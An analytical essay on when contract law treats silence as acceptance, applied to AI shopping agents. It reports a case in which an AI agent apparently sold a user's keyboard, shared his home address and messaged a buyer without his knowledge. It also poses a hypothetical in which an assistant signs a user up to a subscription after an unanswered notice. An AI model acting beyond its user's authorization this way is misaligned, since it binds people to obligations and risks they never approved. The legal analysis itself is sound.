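# Silence as Consent and the Regulation of Commitments Made by AI Agents

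## How contracts are made and what an AI agent can commit a person to

Silence as consent means treating a person's failure to object as agreement. Courts usually don't let one party turn another's silence into a contract. Subscriptions, free trials and automatic renewals get around this because the customer agrees at the start that later inaction will count as consent, and the charges then continue until the customer cancels. For fifty years, regulators have policed sellers who hide these terms or make it difficult to cancel.

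Silence as consent has become a current issue again because software now buys things, takes out subscriptions and accepts terms for people. It sometimes acts on its own initiative, and it can easily send a notice and go ahead if nobody answers. Whether an unanswered notice should bind anyone depends partly on fairly old law about how people make contracts and act for one another, and partly on what the new products do.

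### Offer, acceptance and the objective test

A contract needs an offer and an acceptance. An offer is a proposal on definite terms that needs only the other party's agreement. Acceptance is that agreement, given in words or by conduct. Common-law countries also require consideration, meaning that each side gives something in exchange. In a consumer purchase, the money and the goods meet this requirement. A price on a shelf or a product page is usually an invitation for customers to make an offer. The customer's order is then the offer, and the shop accepts it by confirming the order or sending the goods.

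Judges cannot know what a person privately intended, so they apply an objective test based on what a reasonable person in the other party's position would have taken the words or conduct to mean. The standard American teaching case is *Lucy v. Zehmer*, which Virginia's highest court decided in 1954. Zehmer had been drinking when he wrote and signed, on the back of a restaurant bill, an agreement to sell Lucy a farm for $50,000. He later said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because Lucy had taken him seriously and had good reason to, but there would have been no contract if Lucy had known it was a joke.

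Conduct counts as much as speech in forming a contract. A raised hand at an auction is a bid, and a click on a button marked "Place order" is an order, whatever the person clicking had in mind. Inaction is much harder to interpret, since people do nothing for many reasons, and courts have a separate rule under which it usually does not count as acceptance.

### Principals, agents and software

A principal is the person or firm for whom an agent acts. In law the agent is also a person, either a human being or an organization such as a company, with the legal capacity to take on the role. A real estate agent is a familiar example. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* adds the manager of a whiskey bar who orders mocktail supplies for January, and whose power to commit the bar may never have been written down. An agent in this legal sense owes the principal a fiduciary duty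 to act in the principal's best interests and avoid conflicts of interest.

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a person or firm, such as buying, subscribing or accepting terms. The software industry uses the word "agent" without its legal meaning. Stern and Greenwood explain that in the United States the software cannot be sued or be a party to a contract. English law also starts from the position that an AI system has no legal personality, according to *Retailers need to respond to the rise of agentic AI in commerce*, advice to shops from the law firm Pinsent Masons. So if an AI agent's order binds anybody, it binds a person or company behind the software, usually the user, who is the principal like the owner of the whiskey bar. Lawyers use the term "attribution" for the step from the software's click to the user's obligation.

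### Consumer agents in late 2026

As late as June 2026, this was mostly a topic for conference panels. At one panel, Matt Maher, who runs a technology research firm, said that a customer could not easily get an AI agent to complete a purchase (Kahn, 2026, *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*). Courtney Robinson of the finance platform Akoya added that no standards existed for who is liable when an agent buys something the user did not ask for.

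Meta released its personal agent, Muse, less than three months later, on September 8. Muse can open a browser, fill in forms, negotiate and pay, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that by October 21 more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up, and a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. Osmonbekov (2026) reported these figures in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, and also reported that Meta had to get the payment processor Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week.

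OpenAI followed on September 29 with Dots, which *Introducing dots* describes as "always-on agents." At first they came only with a $100-a-month plan. On December 2 OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 and brought them to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says they are on by default for companies on the ChatGPT Enterprise plan. The potential audience is large, since 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), but that figure gives little indication of how many people have a dot.

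Pinsent Masons report that more than 300 million customers have used Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, which has a "Buy For Me" function. This figure calls for similar caution because it counts everyone who has used Rufus, not only those who let it buy for them. Pinsent Masons also cite a study by the consultancy Bain in which around half of US consumers said they were not ready to let an AI agent handle a whole transaction without them.

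### What an AI agent can commit its user to

A purchase is the simplest commitment. The buyer pays once, so a mistake costs roughly the price of the goods. A subscription takes no more effort to start, but one click leads to a series of charges with no obvious end.

Accepting a site's terms is easier to overlook. Opening an account or checking out often requires ticking a box to accept the terms, and an AI agent can tick it. These terms may forbid AI agents altogether. The restaurant booking service Resy, for instance, has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use AI agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). An agent that accepts such terms could immediately put its user in breach of them. UK retailers must also make sure that consumers understand key information, such as their cancellation rights, and Pinsent Masons think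 that giving this information to the consumer's software is probably not enough.

An AI agent can also make promises by email or message, without a checkout page. In September 2026 Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listing for a computer keyboard. Muse accepted a buyer's offer, gave out Robb's home address and agreed to a pickup. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew nothing about any of this, Sataua (2026) reported in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*. The two men later made amends, so no court had to decide whether there was a sale. Under the objective test, though, a reasonable person in the buyer's position would have thought the keyboard was sold, because he had made an offer and received an acceptance from the seller's own account.

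### Three degrees of initiative

How much the user has to do with a commitment varies a lot from one setup to another.

In cautious designs, the user approves each transaction. One example is ChatGPT Wallet, the payment feature that OpenAI added to Dots in November 2026. The agent helps prepare the purchase, then the user reviews the items and total, chooses a card and passes a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). US subscribers on the $20 plan got the feature on December 2 (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). Meta describes a similar rule for Muse, which checks with the user before "sensitive actions" such as sending an email or making a purchase. Under a rule like this, silence doesn't commit the user to a purchase, because the purchase can't go through without their approval.

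A standing permission is a user's advance approval for a class of future acts, usually with limits on price, seller or time. An example is "Buy this coffee machine if it drops below $200." Muse users can limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period, and a separate program, Sentinel, determines whether an action goes ahead, stops, or goes to the user for approval. Lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorized proceed without a new question. Meta's executives told Axios the reason is that people who have to approve every small action start approving by reflex. That seems right, and it counts against simply asking more often as a cure for unwanted commitments, because a reflexive yes is not much better evidence of consent than silence. OpenAI also expects its users to delegate more over time, as Steele noted.

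In the most extreme case, an agent proposes a transaction that nobody requested and then carries it out. Companies advertise agents that make such proposals. Meta's launch graphic, reproduced in The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, includes the sample message "Halloween is coming up. Want me to order costumes?" OpenAI says that dots "find ways to help before you ask". In one of its examples, a dot notices a $300 price drop on a television the user has already bought, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. In both examples, the agent takes the initiative but waits for the user's answer before placing the order or requesting the refund.

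There is less evidence that consumer agents go on to act without an answer. Robb's keyboard is the clearest case among these products, though not a pure one, since Robb had asked Muse to sell it. He had not approved that buyer, those terms, or a sale that night. Meta was still investigating when Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, wrote that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used authorization it already had. It may also matter that a sale by Marketplace message is neither an email nor a purchase, the two examples Meta gives of actions that need a check. Because overstepping and authorized use can look identical from the outside, the useful category is broad. An AI-initiated commitment is a binding obligation that an AI agent brings about without the principal having asked for that particular transaction, whether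 the agent had a vague standing permission or none.

Companies have a financial incentive to build agents that take more initiative. Osmonbekov reported that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, so Meta would earn money from a suggestion only if it led to an order. A human agent would need the principal's consent before taking a commission from the seller. It is less clear whether a company that runs an AI agent owes its users the same duty. Stern and Greenwood think a court might find that it does, depending on the terms of service and on how the customer set up and used the software.

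### The cat food plan

In a hypothetical case, a user asks an assistant to keep the house supplied with cat food. The assistant finds a plan that is free for the first month and $15 a month after that, and writes, "I will sign you up at 6 p.m. unless you object." The user is on a flight and does not see the message, and the assistant signs up at 6 p.m.

Meta's Halloween message and the cat food message both propose a purchase that the user had not specifically requested. The Halloween message ends in a question, so a user who never replies gets no costumes, whereas a user who never replies to the cat food message gets a subscription.

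It's hard to say which degree of initiative this is. "Keep the house supplied" sounds like a standing permission, and most people would agree that it covers a bag of cat food. It has no limit on price, seller or time, however, and it doesn't mention subscriptions. The assistant apparently had some doubt as well, or it would have had no reason to send a notice. To the seller none of this is visible. The seller receives a completed order with a name, an address and a card number, and a reasonable seller would take that for a yes. The user's side of the story is that there was no decision at all, only a phone in airplane mode. (If the assistant also booked the flight, it had the departure time on record when it picked 6 p.m.)

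Silence may bind this user at four points, and the person or company relying on it changes from one to the next.

1. Before the commitment. The message creates an objection window, a period after a notice during which the recipient can say no, and after which the sender treats silence as approval. This silence is between the user and the user's own assistant. The seller never hears about it.

2. At renewal. When the free month ends, the seller begins to charge $15 a month and takes the user's failure to cancel as consent. A sales term that works like this is a negative option. If the user never looks, the first year costs $165.

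3. After the charge. The $15 shows up on a card statement and the user doesn't complain, perhaps for months. The seller may then argue that the user has adopted the purchase by keeping quiet (and by feeding the cat). Meanwhile the time for disputing the charge with the bank may be running out.

4. When a bank or provider changes its terms. The user's bank, or the company that runs the assistant, announces that new terms will apply from next month to everyone who keeps an account open. One of the new terms could be that any order the assistant places counts as the user's own.

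## When contract law treats silence as acceptance

If the cat food company itself had written to the user, "We will sign you up at 6 p.m. unless you object," a court would easily find that the user owed nothing, because silence in response to an offer is ordinarily not acceptance. The original hypothetical is harder because the message came from the user's own assistant. The rule about unanswered offers is still the place to start, because most of the arguments about whether an unanswered notice should bind anyone first came up in that context, and the rule's exceptions show what courts look for before they treat silence as acceptance.

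### The uncle, the nephew and the horse

The leading English case is *Felthouse v Bindley*, decided by the Court of Common Pleas in 1862. Paul Felthouse had talked to his nephew John about buying one of John's horses. Felthouse thought he had bought it for £30, but John thought he had sold it for 30 guineas (£31.50). When the mistake came to light in January 1861, Felthouse offered to split the difference and pay £30.75. He wrote, "If I hear no more about him, I consider the horse mine."

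John didn't write back, but he told William Bindley, the auctioneer who was about to sell his farm stock, that this horse was already sold. Bindley forgot, and on February 25 he sold the horse for £33 along with the rest of the stock. The uncle sued Bindley for conversion, which means wrongfully dealing with someone else's property. To win, he had to show that he already owned the horse on the day of the auction.

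The uncle won £33 at trial, and the full court then overturned the verdict. Justice Willes accepted that John had privately decided to sell at £30.75. But John had not told his uncle or done anything to bind himself, and the uncle had no right to impose a sale that John could escape only by writing a letter.

One objection to this result is that John wanted to sell, so a rule that protects people from unwanted contracts had defeated a contract that both sides wanted. The uncle's barrister argued that the letter had asked for no reply, and that John had acted on it by telling the auctioneer to keep the horse out of the sale. Willes thought that, even after writing such a letter, the uncle could have withdrawn his offer at any time before John accepted. Justice Keating agreed with the outcome but was less comfortable with it, and said that if the dispute had been between the uncle and the nephew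 "there would probably have been some difficulty."

Keating's remark matters because Bindley was a stranger to the letters. The court also had another reason to find for him. English law then required a signed note, a delivery or a part payment for a sale of goods this valuable, and John's only letter treating the horse as sold to his uncle came two days after the auction. Willes held that even if the two men had made an oral bargain earlier, the late letter couldn't reach back and affect a third party who had dealt with the horse in between. So the uncle would have lost anyway. *Felthouse* became famous for a proposition about silence that the court could have done without, on facts that make the proposition look rather bad. (The nephew, who kept the auction money, came out £2.25 ahead.)

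### Three premises behind the rule

The rule has a better defense than the horse. It rests on three premises:

1. A person who makes an offer has no power to impose a duty to reply on the person who receives it.
2. Silence is ambiguous, so someone who hears nothing back has no good reason to infer a yes.
3. The cost of replying should not fall on a person who asked for nothing.

The premise about duties is hard to deny where the parties are strangers. If it were false, anyone could put anyone else to work by sending a letter. Lawyers call the offeror "master of the offer" because the offeror can usually decide what will count as acceptance, but that power can't include taking away the other person's freedom to ignore the offer. The premise supports excusing the recipient, but it gives no reason to excuse the offeror when the recipient wants the deal, and even less reason to excuse Bindley.

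It also doesn't rule out a duty to reply that the recipient has taken on voluntarily. In *Re Selectmove*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in the 1990s, a company proposed to pay its overdue taxes in instalments. The tax collector said he would get back to the company if the plan was unacceptable, and the company heard nothing. Lord Justice Peter Gibson saw no reason in principle why silence shouldn't count as acceptance when the recipient of an offer has said that it will. The company lost on other grounds, so his remark didn't bind later courts. Still, a free trial that turns into a paid plan relies on much the same idea, except that the seller writes the customer's promise to speak up and the customer only clicks to agree.

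Courts and textbooks usually rely on the premise that silence is ambiguous. Katz (1996), in *When Should an Offer Stick?*, pointed out that arguments of this sort are circular, because what people mean by silence depends partly on how they think the law will treat it. If everyone knew that an unanswered offer became a contract, people who didn't want the contract would say so, and silence would become fairly good evidence of acceptance. Lawmakers therefore can't work out which rule is best from present expectations, although the burden of changing a settled convention may be a decent reason to keep it.

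Katz is right about people who know the rule and read their mail. A person who never opened the letter hasn't signaled anything under any rule, and neither has the cat food user, whose phone was in airplane mode. Changing the legal meaning of silence removes some of the ambiguity and leaves this part exactly where it was. (Philosophers who write about tacit consent have worked out what else has to be true before silence is a sign of agreement.)

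The premise that refusing offers burdens the recipient is stronger when there are many senders, since a single refusal takes almost no effort. If reading and declining an offer takes two minutes and fifteen sellers write each week, the recipient loses half an hour a week. The sellers also have no reason to limit their messages, since each one takes almost no money or effort to send. The premise does depend on the recipient not having solicited the offers, so a business that sends out salesmen to collect orders has little basis for complaining that it must answer them.

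For consumers, this last premise seems to matter most. Better evidence might resolve the ambiguity in a particular case, but it would not justify letting a stranger choose how another person spends the evening.

### The exceptions in American law

The Restatement (Second) of Contracts is a summary of American contract law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers. Courts often follow it, although it isn't legislation. Under section 69, a person who receives an offer (the offeree) accepts by silence only in a short list of situations. Trial courts use the list. For example, New Mexico's standard jury instruction on silence, published by NMOneSource (1991) and amended in 2020, closely follows the list's wording.

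**Taking the benefit of services.** Silence counts as acceptance when a person takes the benefit of services, has a reasonable chance to turn them down, and has reason to know that the other party expects payment. Open Textbooks' *Exceptions* (2016) gives the example of a carpenter who sees a collapsing porch and offers to fix it. If the owner watches him do the work without a word, the owner has to pay. In *Day v. Caton*, a Massachusetts case from 1876, Day built a brick wall on the boundary between his land and Caton's vacant lot. Day said Caton had promised to pay for half of it, and Caton denied this. The court held that a jury could find a promise even without any words, if Caton knew that Day expected payment and let him carry on.

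This exception fits the premises well because the owner of the porch is present, can easily tell the carpenter to stop, and knows that the carpenter will take his silence as acceptance. If any of these facts is missing, the exception doesn't apply. For example, a carpenter who repairs the porch while the owner is on vacation can't recover payment under it.

Silence also counts as acceptance when the offeror has said that it will, or has given the offeree reason to think so, and the offeree stays silent intending to accept. Williston argued for this exception in *The Law Of Contracts*, an American treatise from the early twentieth century, though he admitted that no court had formally stated the argument. He reasoned that if the offer doesn't invite silence as a reply, silence can't make a contract, whatever the offeree was thinking. If the offer does invite it, the silence is still ambiguous,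 and the offeree is free to show that he didn't mean yes. But if he did mean yes, he agreed in a way the offeror authorized, and it is hard to see what the agreement lacks.

Williston argued that silence can be an act of acceptance because it is refraining from speech, and the law already lets people accept an offer by refraining from something. For example, if A promises B $100 for not doing something that B is entitled to do, B accepts by not doing it.

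On this view, leaving aside the requirement of writing, the court in *Felthouse* could well have found a contract if the dispute had been between the uncle and his nephew, John. The uncle invited John to accept by silence, John meant his silence as acceptance, and what he told Bindley was evidence of that.

A practical objection is that only the offeree knows what he meant. If the price of horses jumps after the uncle's letter, John can say he was ignoring the offer, and if the price collapses, he can say he had accepted it. This gives him a free option at the uncle's expense, which seems tolerable because the uncle could have asked for an answer. The exception is also fairly safe for consumers because it never binds anyone who didn't intend to accept, although a consumer may still have to fight about what he intended.

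Williston then went further, suggesting more tentatively that a person who stays silent knowing that others will misread his silence should sometimes be bound by their interpretation. On this view, a person's right to do nothing should give way when "by a word he can prevent a damaging misconception", even if he didn't cause the misconception. This is much less safe, but it depends on what the silent person knew, so it doesn't help a sender who can't show that the message was read.

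**Previous dealings.** Silence counts as acceptance when, because of earlier dealings or for some other reason, the offeree ought to tell the offeror if he doesn't want the deal. The classic case is *Hobbs v. Massasoit Whip Co.*, which the highest court in Massachusetts decided in 1893. Hobbs supplied eelskins to a whip maker. Four or five times he had sent skins without a prior order, and the company had accepted and paid for them. When he sent another batch, the company kept it for months without a word and then refused to pay, by which time the skins no longer existed. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote the opinion upholding the verdict for Hobbs, reasoning that if the company's conduct looked like acceptance, it counted as acceptance, whatever anyone at the company privately thought.

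The earlier shipments made the silence less ambiguous, since in this relationship silence had always meant a sale. They also made it fair to expect a reply, because the company had gone along with the arrangement when it was convenient. Holmes did not need to find that the company intended to accept, which is the main difference from the situation Williston described.

*Cole-McIntyre-Norfleet Co. v. Holloway*, a Tennessee case from 1919, shows what "or for some other reason" can cover. A wholesaler's traveling salesman took an order for meal from Holloway, a country storekeeper. The order was subject to the wholesaler's acceptance, but the wholesaler neither accepted nor refused it for two months. When Holloway asked for the first shipment on May 26, the wholesaler answered that there was no contract. The price of meal had risen sharply in the meantime. The salesman had been visiting every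 week and could have passed on a refusal, and the wholesaler could have written or wired on any day. The court treated the long silence as acceptance. It held that a wholesaler that sends salesmen to solicit orders for perishable goods has a duty to tell customers within a reasonable time if it won't fill them.

The silent party here was the seller, which had solicited the offer. Without a duty to reply, it could have held Holloway's order and filled it only if the market price fell. Holloway, who needed meal for his store, would have had to guess whether to buy it elsewhere.

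**Using the goods.** Under a separate part of section 69, a person who treats offered property as his own accepts the offered terms, unless they are manifestly unreasonable. This is technically conduct, not silence, but the difference is small. *When Silence And Inaction May Amount To Assent*, another part of Williston's treatise, gives the example of a buyer who receives goods on approval and buys them simply by keeping them past a reasonable time. A person who receives goods that nobody ordered also buys them if he takes them knowing that the sender expects to be paid.

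In *Austin v. Burge* (1911), a Missouri court applied this to a newspaper. Burge's father-in-law had paid for a two-year subscription for him, and the paper kept coming after it ended. Twice Burge paid a bill and asked the publisher to stop, but the paper still came, and he kept taking it from the post office and reading it. The court made him pay. The decision is uncomfortable because the court gave more weight to his continued reading than to his explicit refusals. It also gives sellers a reason to keep mailing after a customer has asked them to stop.

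Louisiana's civil code uses a single sentence rather than a list. Under the Louisiana State Legislature's *Acceptance by silence* (1984), an offer is accepted when special circumstances mean that the offeree's silence "leads the offeror reasonably to believe" that there is a contract. This rule easily covers *Hobbs*. Its scope depends mostly on how courts interpret "special", and a court that read the word loosely could do consumers some harm.

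### What the rule costs

Katz (1993), in *Transaction Costs and the Legal Mechanics of Exchange*, used economics to analyze when the law should treat silence as acceptance, and later summarized the answer in the 1996 article. Replying takes effort. People who want the deal have to reply if the law requires a yes, while people who don't want it have to reply if silence counts as a yes. If enough recipients would accept, treating silence as a yes therefore requires fewer replies.

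Suppose 100 households get the same offer, and replying costs each of them $2 in time and bother. If 80 of them want the deal, the ordinary rule, which requires a yes, leads to 80 replies and costs $160. Treating silence as a yes leads to 20 refusals and costs $40. If only 10 want the deal, the ordinary rule costs $20 and treating silence as a yes costs $180.

More generally, let *p* be the share of recipients who want the deal, *a* the cost of saying yes and *r* the cost of saying no. Requiring a yes costs *p* × *a* per recipient, and treating silence as a yes costs (1 − *p*) × *r*. Treating silence as a yes is therefore cheaper when *p* is greater than *r* / (*a* + *r*), which is one half when the two costs are equal. If saying yes still costs $2 but saying no costs $6, perhaps because it means waiting on the phone, more than 75 percent of recipients have to want the deal before treating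 silence as a yes is cheaper.

This simplified argument assumes that everybody reads the offer and sends whatever reply the rule calls for. It also assumes that the rule doesn't change *p*, but the sender chooses whom to write to and what to offer. Katz noted that when silence counts as acceptance, the offeror can take a larger share of the gains by making the recipient bear the cost of refusing. In the example, a seller could offer all 100 households something worthless for $1.90. Refusing costs $2, so a household that wants to minimize its losses does nothing and pays. The seller gets a 100 percent acceptance rate and collects $190 for a product that nobody wanted.

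The cat food user could have refused with one word, so treating silence as a yes saved a few seconds of typing and risked a year of charges. When replying takes so little effort, a silence rule saves very little, and whether it is justified depends on the errors it causes.

### Sales between businesses

Business law starts from the same rule but makes exceptions more readily. The UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG) governs many sales between firms in different countries and generally excludes goods bought for personal use. It is law in 97 countries, according to *The Formation of the CISG Contracts (Smart Contracts and Artificial Intelligence)* (Perales Viscasillas, 2025). Article 18 provides that "Silence or inactivity does not in itself amount to acceptance" (reproduced in UNILEX, *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*).

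The words "in itself" mean that silence can still count as acceptance when other facts support it. In *Rolling Contract Formation*, Schultz (2001) argued that Article 18 doesn't stop a buyer and seller from making a contract in stages, with some terms arriving in the box with the goods, if both intend to. A federal court in New York treated silence as acceptance in *Filanto v. Chilewich* (1992). Chilewich, an export-import firm, sent an Italian shoe manufacturer a draft agreement with an arbitration clause. The manufacturer took about five months to object, and in the meantime Chilewich opened a letter of credit to pay for the shoes. Given the firms' previous dealings, the court held that the manufacturer should have objected promptly, and it sent the dispute to arbitration.

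Trans-Lex, an online collection of principles of international commercial law, states the exceptions more openly. Silence counts as acceptance of an offer if a long-standing business relationship, a practice between the parties or a trade usage required the recipient to reject it. Trans-Lex cites arbitral awards for this rule going back to 1934.

German law goes furthest, with its rule on commercial letters of confirmation. Two merchants negotiate by phone, and one then sends the other a letter setting out what he takes the terms to be. If the recipient doesn't object without undue delay, usually within days, its terms become the contract. This applies even if the letter differs somewhat from what they said on the phone, and it can apply even if the call hadn't quite ended in a deal. The rule grew out of merchants' customs, and courts have limited it. A sender can't rely on it if he deliberately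 misstates the terms, or if his letter strays so far from the negotiations that he couldn't reasonably expect the other side to approve.

This rule differs from the case of the uncle's letter because it requires prior negotiations. A German merchant can't create a contract by writing to a stranger and calling the letter a confirmation. The two must already have been negotiating that particular deal, which gives the recipient good reason to read the letter.

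American law gives merchants' confirmations less effect. Under section 2-201 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly all the states have adopted for sales of goods, a merchant who receives a written confirmation and doesn't object within ten days loses the defense that he never signed anything. The sender still has to prove that the two made a contract.

### Goods that nobody ordered

For consumers, the law has moved in the opposite direction. The common law protected a person who left an unordered package on the shelf, but it gave much less protection to one who opened it and used the contents, as Burge did with his newspaper. Sellers could mail people goods they hadn't ordered, bill them, and count on some to pay out of guilt or confusion.

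In 1970 Congress enacted 39 U.S.C. § 3009, which lets a person who receives unordered merchandise in the mail treat it as a gift and keep it, use it or throw it away without owing the sender anything. Merchandise is unordered if the recipient did not expressly request it or consent to it beforehand. The sender may not send a bill or a demand for payment. The statute makes exceptions for clearly marked free samples and for goods mailed by charities asking for donations.

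Article 27 of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 has the same basic effect but covers services, digital content, water, gas and electricity as well as goods. The consumer doesn't have to pay for an unsolicited supply, and the absence of a response "shall not constitute consent." The Court of Justice of the European Union limited this rule in 2021, in a case about the Dutch water company Waternet. A man had moved into a home that was already connected to the water supply and used the water without signing a contract. The court held that continuing the supply was not the unsolicited selling that the rule forbids, at least where the consumer has no choice of supplier, the charges only cover costs, and the consumer knows that the water isn't free.

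These statutes go further than *Felthouse* by making the sender lose the goods. Under the ordinary rule, a sender whose offer gets no answer is no worse off than before, so he may as well try again. Losing the goods takes away the profit in the $1.90 scheme, and the recipient doesn't have to work out whether eating the biscuits counts as acceptance.

These statutes are weak because they cover only "unordered" goods. Someone who signs up for a free month has ordered something, and the later shipments arrive under terms he accepted at the start, so a seller can avoid the statutes by getting the customer to agree once. With an AI agent, it may not be clear whether the user agreed even once. If the assistant ordered the cat food, whether the user "expressly requested" it depends on whether the order counts as the user's act or the assistant's.

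### Why merchants' silence binds them more often

Most cases that hold people to their silence involve businesses, such as a whip maker, a wholesaler and a shoe manufacturer. This is partly because businesses have the relationships that the exceptions require. They deal with the same partners repeatedly and learn what silence means. By the fifth shipment of eelskins, for example, both the seller and the whip maker know how to interpret it. A consumer who gets a letter from an unfamiliar company has no such history.

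Replying is also easier for a business, which already pays staff to open the mail and read orders and confirmations. Its silence tends to do more harm, because the other firm may be buying materials, booking ships or turning away other suppliers in the meantime. When prices move quickly, a merchant who is free to stay silent can also speculate at the other firm's expense, as the Tennessee wholesaler could have done with Holloway's meal.

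The rule is also reciprocal between merchants. A German merchant who has to answer a confirmation letter this week may send one next week, so over the years the rule helps him about as often as it hurts him. Consumers don't send confirmation letters to phone companies, so in consumer sales a rule that bound both sides to their silence would bind almost only the consumer.

AI agents could change part of this. A consumer whose assistant reads every message and can answer in a second is more like a firm with a mailroom, and sellers may well argue that such a person has no excuse for not replying. The argument has some force, since replying would take the consumer little effort. But having someone to open the mail was never enough by itself to create a duty to answer it. The whip company had also done business with Hobbs before, and the wholesaler had sent its salesman to Holloway's store.

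## What makes silence a sign of consent

Courts have built up their exceptions case by case, mostly by looking at how the parties had dealt with each other before. Philosophers have looked for a more general account of when silence means yes, largely because of a problem about government. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought that a government has authority only over people who have consented to it, but hardly anyone has done so in words. Locke argued that people consent tacitly by owning land in a country, lodging there or even traveling on its highways, which makes tacit consent almost impossible to avoid.

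### Chairman Jones's meeting

The American philosopher A. John Simmons thought this stretched the idea much too far. He worked out what tacit consent requires in a 1976 article, *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation*, and revised the account in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). On his account, consent gives someone else a right to act where normally only the consenting person is free to act.

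Simmons gives the example of a board meeting. At the end, Chairman Jones announces that the next meeting will be on Tuesday at 8:00 instead of the usual Thursday and that attendance is mandatory, then asks for objections. Nobody speaks. Simmons holds that the members have consented as fully as if they had shouted "aye," so Jones has gained the right to move the meeting and they have an obligation to come.

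On this account, silence is a sign of consent if it meets five conditions:

1. It is perfectly clear that consent is appropriate in the situation, and the person is aware of this. Someone who is asleep or didn't hear the question doesn't qualify.
2. There is a definite period of reasonable length for objecting, and the person knows the acceptable way to object.
3. The point at which it becomes too late to object is obvious, or someone has made it clear to the person.
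4. The acceptable way of objecting is reasonable and reasonably easy to carry out.
5. Objecting would not have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

If a silence fails condition 1, 2 or 3, it may mean only that the person didn't understand what was happening, didn't know how to object or thought there was more time. Simmons illustrates condition 4 with a board whose traditions let members object only by doing a perfect back handspring. For condition 5, he imagines that Jones is also the local magistrate and that anyone who objects is dismissed and imprisoned. Being nervous about talking to Jones, or afraid that he might refuse a lift to the train station, doesn't invalidate the consent.

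Simmons also requires all consent, spoken or silent, to be voluntary and intentional. Locke's travelers fail this requirement and most of the five conditions. Simmons allows that people who enjoy the benefits of government may owe it something, but thinks they would owe it out of fairness or gratitude. Fairness may also explain why Burge had to pay for his newspaper better than consent does.

### Tacit consent, presumed consent and useful defaults

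Presumed consent is a guess about what a person wants or would say if asked. Organ donation is the standard example. Before May 2020, donors in England signed a register. Now an adult who hasn't objected generally counts as willing. Williams and Manson (2022) explain in *‘Take my kidneys but not my corneas’* that people defend such systems in two different ways.

One defense of treating silence as consent is that most silent people are willing. Before the law changed, 65 percent of people in England said they were willing to donate organs, but only 39 percent had registered. This defense depends on good evidence about preferences, because people also stay silent when they don't know the law, don't know how to object, haven't got around to it or have no view. The evidence must also be about the specific thing people are presumed to consent to. Williams and Manson imagine a country where 85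 percent of people would donate organs in general but only 35 percent would donate their corneas. Citing the 85 percent to justify taking corneas from everyone who stayed silent would be misleading. Similarly, nearly all cat owners want cat food, but this is poor evidence that they want a $15 monthly plan from a particular seller.

The other defense is that silence is itself an act of permission, as at Jones's meeting. This is tacit consent, and it doesn't depend on what the person prefers. A board member who hates Tuesdays but says nothing has still consented. Surveys therefore can't establish tacit consent, and the conditions must hold for each person separately. Someone must also have the standing to decide that silence will count as consent. Williams and Manson quote the philosopher Ben Saunders, who leaves this decision to "an appropriate authority," such as the chair of a meeting or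 a legitimate state. A seller or an AI assistant has no obvious authority of this kind unless the customer granted it earlier.

A default can also be justified on grounds other than consent. Employers in the UK must enroll most of their employees in a workplace pension, and an employee who opts out within a month gets the contributions back. The argument for automatic enrollment is that most people end up better off, partly because the employer has to pay in too. That argument applies even to an employee who threw away the enrollment letter unread. It would fail if fees used up the savings, no matter how many employees had stayed silent.

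The company behind an assistant could defend treating silence as consent by saying that users usually like what the assistant picks, that they had a chance to object, and that the arrangement saves them time. Each claim needs different evidence. To use the argument for automatic pension enrollment, a subscription seller would have to show that customers who forgot about the subscription were better off for paying, which seems hard to show for an unused gym membership.

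### State of mind or communication

Philosophers disagree about what consent is. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, argue that it is just an attitude, which a person can have without telling anyone. Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, argues that consent releases someone from a duty only if behavior expresses it, and that the behavior must be communication when the stakes are high.

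Suppose a man would be happy for his neighbor to borrow a mug but has never said so, and the neighbor takes it. On the attitude view, the neighbor had permission, though he is to blame if he had no good reason to think he had it. On Dougherty's view, the neighbor did not have permission.

*Felthouse* seems to support Dougherty, since the nephew's private decision to sell wasn't enough. But Alexander and his coauthors can accept the result, because they agree that promises require communication, and a sale is largely an exchange of promises. Their disagreement with Dougherty applies more directly to the user and the assistant. Letting an assistant act is consent in Simmons's strict sense, much like letting a friend handle one's finances, one of his examples.

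Bolinger's *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* makes what seems to be the best argument for the communication side. Arnold asks Beth, a surgeon, to perform an elective operation that would probably improve his life. If Beth's permission depended on what Arnold really wanted, she might wrong him even after he had sincerely said yes, because people misjudge their own desires, so a careful surgeon might refuse. If saying yes is enough, Arnold bears the risk of being wrong about what he wants, and Beth can operate. Bolinger concludes that communicating consent is normally sufficient even without the intention to consent, and that this calls for strict limits on which behavior can count as communicating it.

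Those limits matter a great deal for silence, because a rule that treats silence as consent can shift the same risk onto someone who did nothing, whereas Arnold at least chose to speak. Even on the attitude view, an assistant can't observe whether its user is pleased, so it needs good evidence before it acts. Both sides can therefore use something like Simmons's conditions, either as part of what consent is or as a test of the evidence for it.

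### Unread, costly and ignored notices

The cat food user never saw the notice, so condition 1 is not met. The user had no attitude toward the plan and communicated nothing about it, and so did not consent under either theory.

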